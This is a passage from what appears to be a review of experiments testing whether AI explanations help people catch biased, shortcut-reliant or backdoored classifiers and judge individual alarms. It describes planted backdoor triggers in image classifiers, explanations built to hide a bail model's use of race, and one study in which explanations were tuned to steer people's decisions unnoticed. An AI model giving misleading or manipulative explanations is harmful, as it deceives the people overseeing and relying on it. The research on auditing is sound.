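The best-known experiment appeared in the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, which they picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

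The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

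| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large, but the task was easy. Snow is easy to see and name, and it obviously isn't part of a wolf. The two mistakes also suggested that snow mattered, and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. A radiologist looking for traces of a particular X-ray machine would have none of these advantages.

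The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, the flaw that Wixted warns about, so the students may simply have become suspicious of any classifier. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a much larger experiment with better controls. Its 1,150 online participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. The experiment included a similar wolf and husky task. One group saw explanations alongside the examples, and another saw only the examples. A control group saw maps showing which parts of each image naturally catch the eye. These maps contain no information about the classifier.

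The control group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than the group without explanations. This makes it less likely that the students in the LIME experiment improved only because the extra pictures held their attention. It also means an irrelevant heatmap can leave people with a worse understanding of a model than no heatmap.

### Choosing between two models

Asking people to choose between a better and a worse model tests more directly whether they can tell them apart. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with their classifier of messages about Christianity and atheism, which relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", and a second version they trained after removing many of these words. The flawed classifier was more accurate on test messages from the original collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

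Online workers without expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. They saw at most six messages, with at most six words in each explanation. The workers were good at picking the better classifier with both explanation methods tested, although the original test results favored the worse one. They did even better when software selected messages that covered the most important words than when messages were chosen at random.

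In another task, workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the classifier worked much better on the websites. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. Of an average of 200 deleted words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers.

Words suit this kind of judgement because a reader knows at once that "Host" has nothing to do with atheism. Heatmaps require more interpretation. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested heatmaps on two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained properly, and the other was trained on photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains, so it was actually a car detector.

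The researchers recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. Participants studied 32 photographs with both networks' predictions. They then answered 15 questions about which network they would use at a station or which was more likely to be right about a particular photograph. Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Others saw an artificial "oracle" heatmap that the researchers had designed to reveal the right answer. Half of the heatmap groups saw heatmaps only with the initial examples, while the other half also saw them with the questions.

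Participants without heatmaps answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. The other groups' results were these:

| Heatmap | With the examples only | With the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these results differed significantly from 67.8%. With about six people in each group, the margins of error were around ten percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The two SmoothGrad groups also differed by 31 points, which is another reason to be cautious about any single figure.

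Anyone who understood the oracle heatmaps could have answered almost every question correctly, yet participants who saw them still got about a quarter wrong. They also interpreted the same simple patterns very differently. One thought the better network responded to "long horizontal smears", while another concluded that the car detector responded to any coherent object.

The oracle heatmaps may have helped people describe the fault. Five of the 12 people who saw them mentioned the networks' different behaviour with cars and other vehicles, compared with one of the six who saw no heatmaps. These numbers are too small to establish a difference. Noticing the fault also does not always lead to better choices, since the oracle groups' choices did not clearly improve.

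Heatmaps can also distract people from simpler evidence. In a companion task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer. Among those without heatmaps, 83% noticed that the answer did not change when the network had originally detected no bus or train. Only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM heatmaps noticed this. Some in this group instead came up with elaborate theories, such as ones about the angle of the vehicle.

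### With and without a warning

In both comparisons, participants knew that one model was better, but a hospital considering a single detector doesn't know whether it is faulty. Adebayo and colleagues recreated this situation with 200 people and the dog-breed classifiers from their work on planted shortcuts. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts.

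Participants saw sound and faulty classifiers with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for concepts, a ranking of the most influential training images, or predictions alone. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were these:

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, with warning | Faulty, with warning |
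|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty classifiers conclusively. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected them. This was the only condition in which the median rating fell below the middle of the scale.

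TCAV probably had an advantage because it gives each named concept a score, so people who know about a possible shortcut can check its score. With a heatmap, they have to judge whether a bright patch on a tag is bright enough to matter. But, as in the computational tests, TCAV helps only with concepts that someone has thought to test.

The ratings are somewhat more encouraging than the conclusion suggests. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the faulty classifier a median rating one point lower than the sound one, whereas people who saw no explanations rated both the same. The explanations may have made participants unsure about the faulty classifier, which could be enough to prompt a hospital to run another test. Showing people influential training images was less useful because, without a warning, it lowered both classifiers' ratings equally. People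 became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

A one-point difference deserves some caution, though. Participants who had a warning but no explanation gave the faulty classifier a higher median rating than the sound one, probably by chance or because of a quirk of the examples. Also, only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field, so the results may underestimate what experienced auditors can do.

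### Naming a hidden trigger

People who know that a model has a backdoor still have to find out what triggers it. Casper and colleagues asked 1,000 online participants, in ten groups of 100, to identify the triggers of the 12 backdoors in their image classifier. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different feature synthesis method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine methods. For each backdoor, participants chose the trigger from eight options.

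With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. Some of these answers must have been lucky guesses. If k is the share of cases in which people recognised the trigger, and they otherwise guessed at random, then

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

This gives a k of about 0.42. The average includes the style backdoors, which none of the methods revealed. Every question in the test had a real trigger among the answers, so false alarms were impossible, and the test did not measure how often the same pictures would make people suspect a sound model.

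*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest in which other teams tried to beat the 49%. One team did so by improving an existing method that trains an image generator to produce possible triggers. The style triggers were still hard to identify.

The contest also had a harder task without multiple-choice options. The organisers had hidden four more backdoors in the network, with everyday objects as triggers. A spoon in an image triggered the label "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". The triggers worked between 18% and 40% of the time. All five teams that submitted guesses found the spoon, and two found all four triggers.

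Some of the wrong guesses were sensible. One team suggested boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag" and a barrel as the trigger for "drum". An ordinary classifier might well make these associations, so a method that looks for features associated with a punching bag can easily find boxing gloves instead of the planted fault.

Both of the fully successful teams got around this problem by comparing the suspect network with a clean one. One method, TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV that needs only a concept's name and no example images, so it can test a long list of concepts quickly. It then looks for concepts that influence the suspect network much more than the clean one. Boxing gloves should make both networks more likely to label an image a punching bag, but a potted plant should have that effect only on the backdoored network.

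The concept still has to be on the list, and the method works best with a clean network for the same task. Researchers can easily get such a network for a standard set of photographs, but a hospital that buys a commercial detector usually can't.

### When the explanation hides the fault

People can also fail because the explanation leaves out what they need to know. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested this with law students and a bail model that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender, which the students had overwhelmingly said such a model must not use.

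In the main experiment, 41 students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Some saw the model's actual rules, which were simple enough to read, and others saw one of three explanations. Of the students who saw the rules, 9.1% trusted the model, as did 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. The other two explanations were misleading and left out race and gender; 70% of the students who saw one and 88% of those who saw the other trusted the model.

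Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but a rise from about one in ten to almost nine in ten is too large to dismiss. The students weren't careless, since almost all of them rejected the model when they could see the problem, and their written reasons showed that they had looked for race and gender. A notice that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, did not keep them from being misled.

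The misleading explanations also did well on a common measure of quality. Each was a simple model whose predictions matched the bail model's in 97% to 98% of cases. Other facts about a defendant can correlate with race, so an explanation can match a model's predictions while misstating which facts the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that this can happen even when the predictions match perfectly. Developers who report only how well an explanation agrees with a detector's output therefore haven't shown that it correctly describes how the detector works.

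The researchers let six other students explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the idea is sensible, because people who can choose their own questions depend less on what the supplier chooses to show.

An explanation can be true and still mislead. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy is misleading because predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

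All 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions and basic information about who had developed it. One group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. Another saw these statistics, the exam results of similar candidates, and charts comparing the candidate with others. All of this information was correct, but none of it showed how the model made its predictions.

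The group with the most information trusted the model more than the group with the least (average scores of 25.3 and 16.8). Both groups with extra information also rated the model as fairer on race, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9. The differences for gender, general bias and ethics were not statistically significant. Participants with the least information were the most likely to notice a problem with race or gender in the predictions (12 of 28).

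Nobody in any group fully worked out what drove the model. Three people were partly right, including one who named race and family income. Seeing a chart for every feature probably encouraged people to assume the model used them all. An analyst who receives a long list of traffic statistics with each alarm could make the same mistake about an intrusion detector.

The two experiments show that explanations can greatly increase trust in a model that most people would reject if they understood it. Neither experiment included a fair model, so they don't show how much the same explanations would have raised trust in a fair model.

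### Audits that exposed real shortcuts

Explanations have also helped researchers find faults that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that both did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards through a model to divide its output score among the pixels. For some photographs of horses, the heatmap for one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider, while the heatmap for the other, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner.

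That corner contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. The researchers found this previously unnoticed tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. To test whether the older classifier depended on it, they cut the tag out of horse pictures, which made that classifier much less confident but barely affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

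*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a more consequential case, the detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported detectors that did this with high accuracy. Some scientists suspected that these models relied on arrows and other irrelevant marks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The two people who audited the detectors were medical students working towards doctorates in computer science, so they knew both how X-rays should look and how the detectors worked.

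They had a good reason for suspicion before they produced a single heatmap. Developers had typically taken the X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore separate the two groups perfectly. The audit then proceeded in several steps:

1. The researchers trained detectors in the same way as the published ones and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance.
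2. They looked for other causes. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did models tested only on infected patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease.
3. They produced heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.
4. They trained other networks to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, but they often added or removed the letters as well.
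5. They swapped the letters between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. This shifted the detectors' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

The swap in the last step is the strongest evidence that the detectors used the letters. Highlighted letters alone would not have been enough, because Adebayo and colleagues showed that heatmaps can highlight a tag that a network ignores. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a later study, reports heatmaps that highlighted relevant areas of the lungs along with tubes, wires and annotations, which it describes only as possible signs of a shortcut. Sicker patients have more tubes, so a detector could easily learn to rely on them, but a heatmap can't establish that it did.

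DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanations should be required before hospitals use such models, because tests at other hospitals can miss shortcuts that also work there. Patient position, for example, differed between infected and uninfected people in both of their datasets. This is a good argument for examining how a detector reaches its verdicts as well as how accurate it is. But the heatmaps were only one part of an investigation that also involved new data, retrained models and altered images. The result gives little reason to expect a radiologist who sees a heatmap beside each verdict to find the same fault.

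The two audits resemble each other more than they resemble the experiments on participants. The auditors could run the models as often as they liked, had a second classifier or another hospital's X-rays for comparison, and confirmed their suspicions by changing the images. The suspicious marks were also present in the images they inspected, whereas a backdoor's trigger would be absent. Prior suspicion helped with the X-rays but wasn't essential, since nobody had suspected the tag on the horse pictures.

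Published successes don't show how often audits fail, because an auditor who overlooks a shortcut has nothing to report. Casper and colleagues note that interpretability tools have found previously unknown faults in comparatively few cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues document a rare example of a miss. They had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of photographs by hand but missed one of the neural network's shortcuts, which was to treat strips along a picture's borders as a sign of an aeroplane. The software had added these strips to make the pictures square, and for aeroplanes they were usually a plain sky blue.

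The researchers discovered this only when they used software to group similar heatmaps from the whole collection. A person then had to look at only a few groups for each class, and in one of the aeroplane groups the heatmaps concentrated on the borders. Changing the fill in the strips strongly affected the network's answers, which confirmed the finding. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes tools for this kind of analysis and uses them to recreate the horse example.

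More recent work also automates part of the interpretation. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a system that searches the explanations of many recordings for recurring sounds and describes them in words. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in their training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The system clearly named three of the four and raised no false alarms about classifiers without shortcuts. It described the fourth as a continuous sound, so a person would still have had to work out that it was wind.

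## How explanations affect the acceptance of individual alarms

An auditor can study a detector for weeks, but an operator often has only minutes to accept or reject an alarm. Even a sound detector is sometimes wrong about an event or patient. An explanation improves operators' decisions if it helps them reject false alarms without making them reject correct ones.

### A biased model in hospital

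Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues (2023) tested whether 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states would catch a bad model if they could see its reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

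Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. In six further cases they also saw a model's ratings. Three of these cases came with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to see a heatmap with each rating. Compared with 73.0%, accuracy changed by these amounts:

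| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps produced a gain of 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have undone much of the harm or none of it. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

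The heatmaps also barely changed how much the clinicians' accuracy depended on the quality of the model. Their accuracy was 14.2 points higher with the accurate model than with the biased one when they had no heatmaps, and 13.5 points higher when they did. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to recognise and ignore the biased model, the gap would have shrunk to about four points.

For one patient with pneumonia, the accurate model's heatmap highlighted a medically relevant part of the lung. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age, which shows in bone density, and then presented it as a pneumonia detector. For a patient without pneumonia, its heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia despite this visible warning.

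To benefit from that heatmap, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, understand that the model had based its rating on them, conclude that the rating was worthless and go back to the other evidence. Highlighting a collarbone doesn't show that the model was estimating age. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The researchers suggested that clinicians might need more practice with such explanations, or that descriptions in words might work better than images.

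Telling clinicians about bias may not be enough. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw heatmaps still gave the faulty classifiers a median rating in the middle of the scale. The clinicians had a harder task, because they had to recognise the fault while making a diagnosis.

### Heatmaps and similar examples

A different kind of explanation might have worked better. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with similar examples in an experiment with 320 online participants. Participants saw photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that most raises the score. Others saw the three training images with the predicted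 label whose representations in the classifier were closest to the photograph's. A control group saw heatmaps from separate software that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

One task used photographs of 1,000 kinds of thing, many of them everyday objects, and the other used 120 breeds of dog. The classifier had labelled a third of the selected images correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. Participants judged the labels correctly this often:

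| Shown with the label and confidence | General photographs | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People judged general photographs significantly better with similar examples than with Grad-CAM, but they judged dog photographs significantly worse with similar examples than with no explanation. Extremal perturbation also made people significantly worse at judging dog photographs. The small drop with Grad-CAM could be due to chance.

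Familiarity probably explains much of the reversal. Most people can see that a bird in a photograph doesn't match three pictures of a different bird, but few can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. If the classifier confuses the two breeds, its three examples will show the wrong one but still look much like the dog in the photograph, so people may accept the wrong answer. An analyst who compares a new alarm with old ones could make the same mistake when harmless and malicious events look alike.

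Participants did about as well on both tasks with the control heatmaps, which contained no information about the classifier, as they did with Grad-CAM. Any information Grad-CAM gave about the classifier's reasons therefore did not measurably help them.

About two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. No group scored that high with dogs. Participants accepted too many wrong labels, and neither heatmaps nor similar examples corrected this.

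Heatmaps looked more useful when the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. On general photographs, people then scored 84.8% when they saw only the label and confidence, and up to 88.8% with heatmaps. Software that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level scored 80.8%. On images of dogs, the same kind of software scored 81.1%, and people scored lower with or without heatmaps.

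The mix of right and wrong verdicts may account for part of this change. An explanation that only makes people more accepting raises accuracy when most verdicts are right and lowers it when most are wrong. In an alarm queue like Axelsson's, where 2% of alarms are true, accepting five percentage points more of both the true and the false alarms would lower accuracy by 4.8 points.

### Whether doctors use the explanation

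An explanation might fail because operators misread it or because they hardly look at it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked while they treated a mannequin in a simulation. The doctors first prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctors could change their prescription. The AI was fictional, and some of its recommendations were dangerous. It recommended treatment instead of detecting disease, but the doctors, like operators of a detector, had to decide whether to accept a doubtful output.

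The doctors paid more attention to the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 gaze fixations, compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The doctors evidently noticed that something was wrong with the doses, but there was no clear sign that they used the explanations to find out what.

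The doctors' opinions of the explanations also matched poorly with what they looked at. They rated the explanations 3.2 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave only 1.4 to the one that showed examples from the training data. Yet they looked at that explanation the most of the four, relative to its size on the screen. Looking at an explanation doesn't prove that a doctor used it, and the doctors may have looked longer at the examples because the examples were hard to understand.

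Replacing an explanation with a wrong one tests more directly whether people use it. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, with an AI that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians first chose doses for 40 patients without AI. They later chose again after seeing the AI's dose, and a third time after also seeing an explanation of that dose. The researchers measured error as the average difference from the dose a panel of specialists had chosen.

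| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.2 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.8 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.5 |

The explanations themselves did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Only the four junior clinicians were significantly more accurate with AI and explanations than without AI, but both juniors and seniors became more confident. Everyone worked through the steps in the same order, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

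In ten cases, the researchers then kept the AI's dose but secretly shuffled which factors had supposedly raised or lowered it. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The benefit of the AI shrank and sometimes reversed, particularly for junior clinicians. This shows that the clinicians did read the explanations, which the doctors in the simulated hospital room may not have done.

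It is less clear that the clinicians were misled, because the researchers' measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and a senseless explanation ought to make a clinician less confident. But the recommended dose was as good as before, so anyone who rejected it because of the bad explanation made a mistake. A bad explanation can therefore lead to worse decisions even when the model is sound.

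The researchers had also made the normal explanations in this experiment more plausible. After doctors reviewed earlier versions, the researchers added penalties for explanations that contradicted medical knowledge, such as one in which a fall in blood glucose increased the dose. The explanations' top ten factors then included 80.6% of the factors the experts had chosen, up from 58.6%. Clinicians may find such explanations easier to use, but the penalties would tend to hide any medically absurd rule the model had learned.

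### Stated trust and reliance

Studies that only ask people about their trust give a more favourable picture of explanations. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation, so most of the evidence concerns what people say. The evidence also doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust.

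Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, measured both stated trust and reliance. They used SHAP explanations to teach 360 people to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, then asked them how much they trusted the AI. Participants were then tested on 20 new mushrooms. For each one, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They gained 15 points for a correct answer and lost 10 or 25 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

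The AI was right about 16 of the 20 mushrooms. Handing it every decision would therefore have earned an average of 7 points per mushroom under the harsher penalty, while guessing would have lost 5. After the training, participants said they tended to trust the AI, but their choices about whether to hand over decisions differed substantially from the trust they reported. Letting people adjust a mushroom's features and watch the explanation change made no significant difference to their satisfaction with the explanations or to their trust after training.

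Stated trust can therefore be higher than reliance. In the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, explanations lowered acceptance but seemed to raise trust. The clinicians in Jabbour's study made the opposite error by relying on models that deserved no trust. A hospital could not distinguish these two situations by surveying its staff about a new detector, and could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

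Confidence is no more reliable as a measure. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages even though the explanation had not improved their accuracy. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time and would have done much better by accepting every answer. The explanations failed to persuade them to accept good advice, although explanations are often blamed for making people too trusting.

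Lower trust can also be a good result. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers ten studies of how explanations affected clinicians' attitudes. Trust and similar attitudes rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three. Some of the falls occurred when the AI explained incorrect advice, when clinicians should trust it less. Researchers who count only higher trust as success would record these falls as failures.

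### Results across many studies

Individual experiments differ widely, so researchers have tried to combine them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies with a total of 7,706 participants to compare people who received AI advice with explanations to people who received the advice alone. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

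The quality of the studies affected even this small benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05, not significant |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

AI with explanations improved people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI. A supplier could truthfully advertise that "explainable AI" makes people more accurate, although nearly all of the gain would come from the AI's answers. Haag found no significant differences between attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals, but the margins of error were wide, so differences could exist.

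Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined whether people and AI together did better than whichever was better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse on average, and explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

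Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment that had three and used the same design for all three. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of the two tasks.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who can barely recognise a fake review probably also struggle to recognise when a detector has got one wrong. To help them, an explanation would have to supply knowledge they lack. In bird identification, by contrast, people already knew enough to correct the AI. This fits the results of Nguyen and colleagues with general photographs and dogs. It also weakens the case for the common plan of using a person as a safeguard for a detector that is better than the person.

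Published results in medicine look better at first. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of how clinicians use explanations. They counted how many results went in each direction for several outcomes, including safety, which here means whether explanations reduced the uncritical acceptance of wrong verdicts.

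| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six of the 51 studies measured the outcome that matters most for a faulty detector, and their results showed no clear pattern. In one, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where its advice was deliberately wrong. In another, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. The review also reports studies in which explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly increased acceptance.

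The count of 23 positive results for clinical decisions probably overstates what explanations add. In one study that the review cites as a success, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with AI alone, and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not significant. About two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight took place during real emergency care, where 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses after seeing the AI's predictions and heatmaps.

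*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports results from 13 studies that compared AI with and without explanations. Five found better performance with explanations, six found no effect and two found worse performance.

### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and a person who wants to be sure must solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is quick even though finding a route may take a long time.

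An attribution usually doesn't let the reader check whether an alarm is correct. If a fake-review detector highlights the words "amazing" and "husband", the reader learns which words influenced the verdict but not whether the review is fake. Readers may find the highlights convincing if they already suspect the review and dismiss them if they don't.

Fok and Weld compared this idea with 29 results from earlier research. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including a study of fraud detection, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it did just as well without explanations. The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, when the results were already public. A stronger test would classify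 the explanations before anyone ran the experiments.

The theory also needs to account for effort, since an operator may be able to check an answer and still not bother. Suppose that an analyst expects one in ten verdicts to be wrong and that each mistake causes an hour of extra work. A check that always finds the error then saves six minutes on average. If the check takes ten minutes, it makes sense to accept the verdict unchecked, and automation bias may be a reasonable response to a lack of time. If an explanation shortens the check to two minutes, checking becomes worthwhile.

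An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) supports this account. They gave people mazes with an AI's answer and a highlighted path. Fok and Weld report that the paths made checking faster on average and that people and AI did better together than either alone. But explanations also take time to read, and *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, another 2026 review, describes studies in which they slowed people down or, when people received several kinds at once, increased their mental effort.

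In the maze example, a drawn route can prove that a way through exists, but one blocked route doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, an intrusion detector can support an alarm by pointing to a log entry that shows a stolen file leaving the network, and the analyst can look it up. But no single log entry can show that an intrusion did not happen. Explanations that analysts can check are therefore much better for exposing false alarms than for finding misses.

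Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to individual decisions. If a drawn route is valid, it doesn't matter how the AI found it. This seems right for the analyst's next decision, and it suggests that suppliers should show evidence instead of feature scores. But checking the evidence only supports trust in one answer. If the detector had reached the right verdict by recognising an address from its training data, the log entry would still confirm the alarm without revealing the shortcut.

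Plausibility is another possible cause of failure. Fok and Weld cite research in which simply adding an explanation made people trust AI recommendations more, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. That could explain why operators accept a wrong verdict with a convincing heatmap. Plausibility doesn't explain Jabbour's results, since the biased model's heatmap highlighted bones and clinicians followed the model anyway. In the insulin experiment, nonsensical explanations did affect people's decisions. Those explanations listed familiar factors such as blood glucose and earlier doses, so clinicians could recognise nonsense more easily than in a heatmap.

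Li and Yin found that explanations tuned to a model of human behaviour could steer people's decisions, usually without their noticing anything odd (*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, NeurIPS 2024).

### Explanations that have helped

Some experiments report clear benefits. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 online participants without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some had no AI, some saw its prediction, and some saw both the prediction and an explanation. The explanations improved performance. Participants could read the short reports themselves, which may have made the AI's reasons easier to check than a heatmap on an X-ray.

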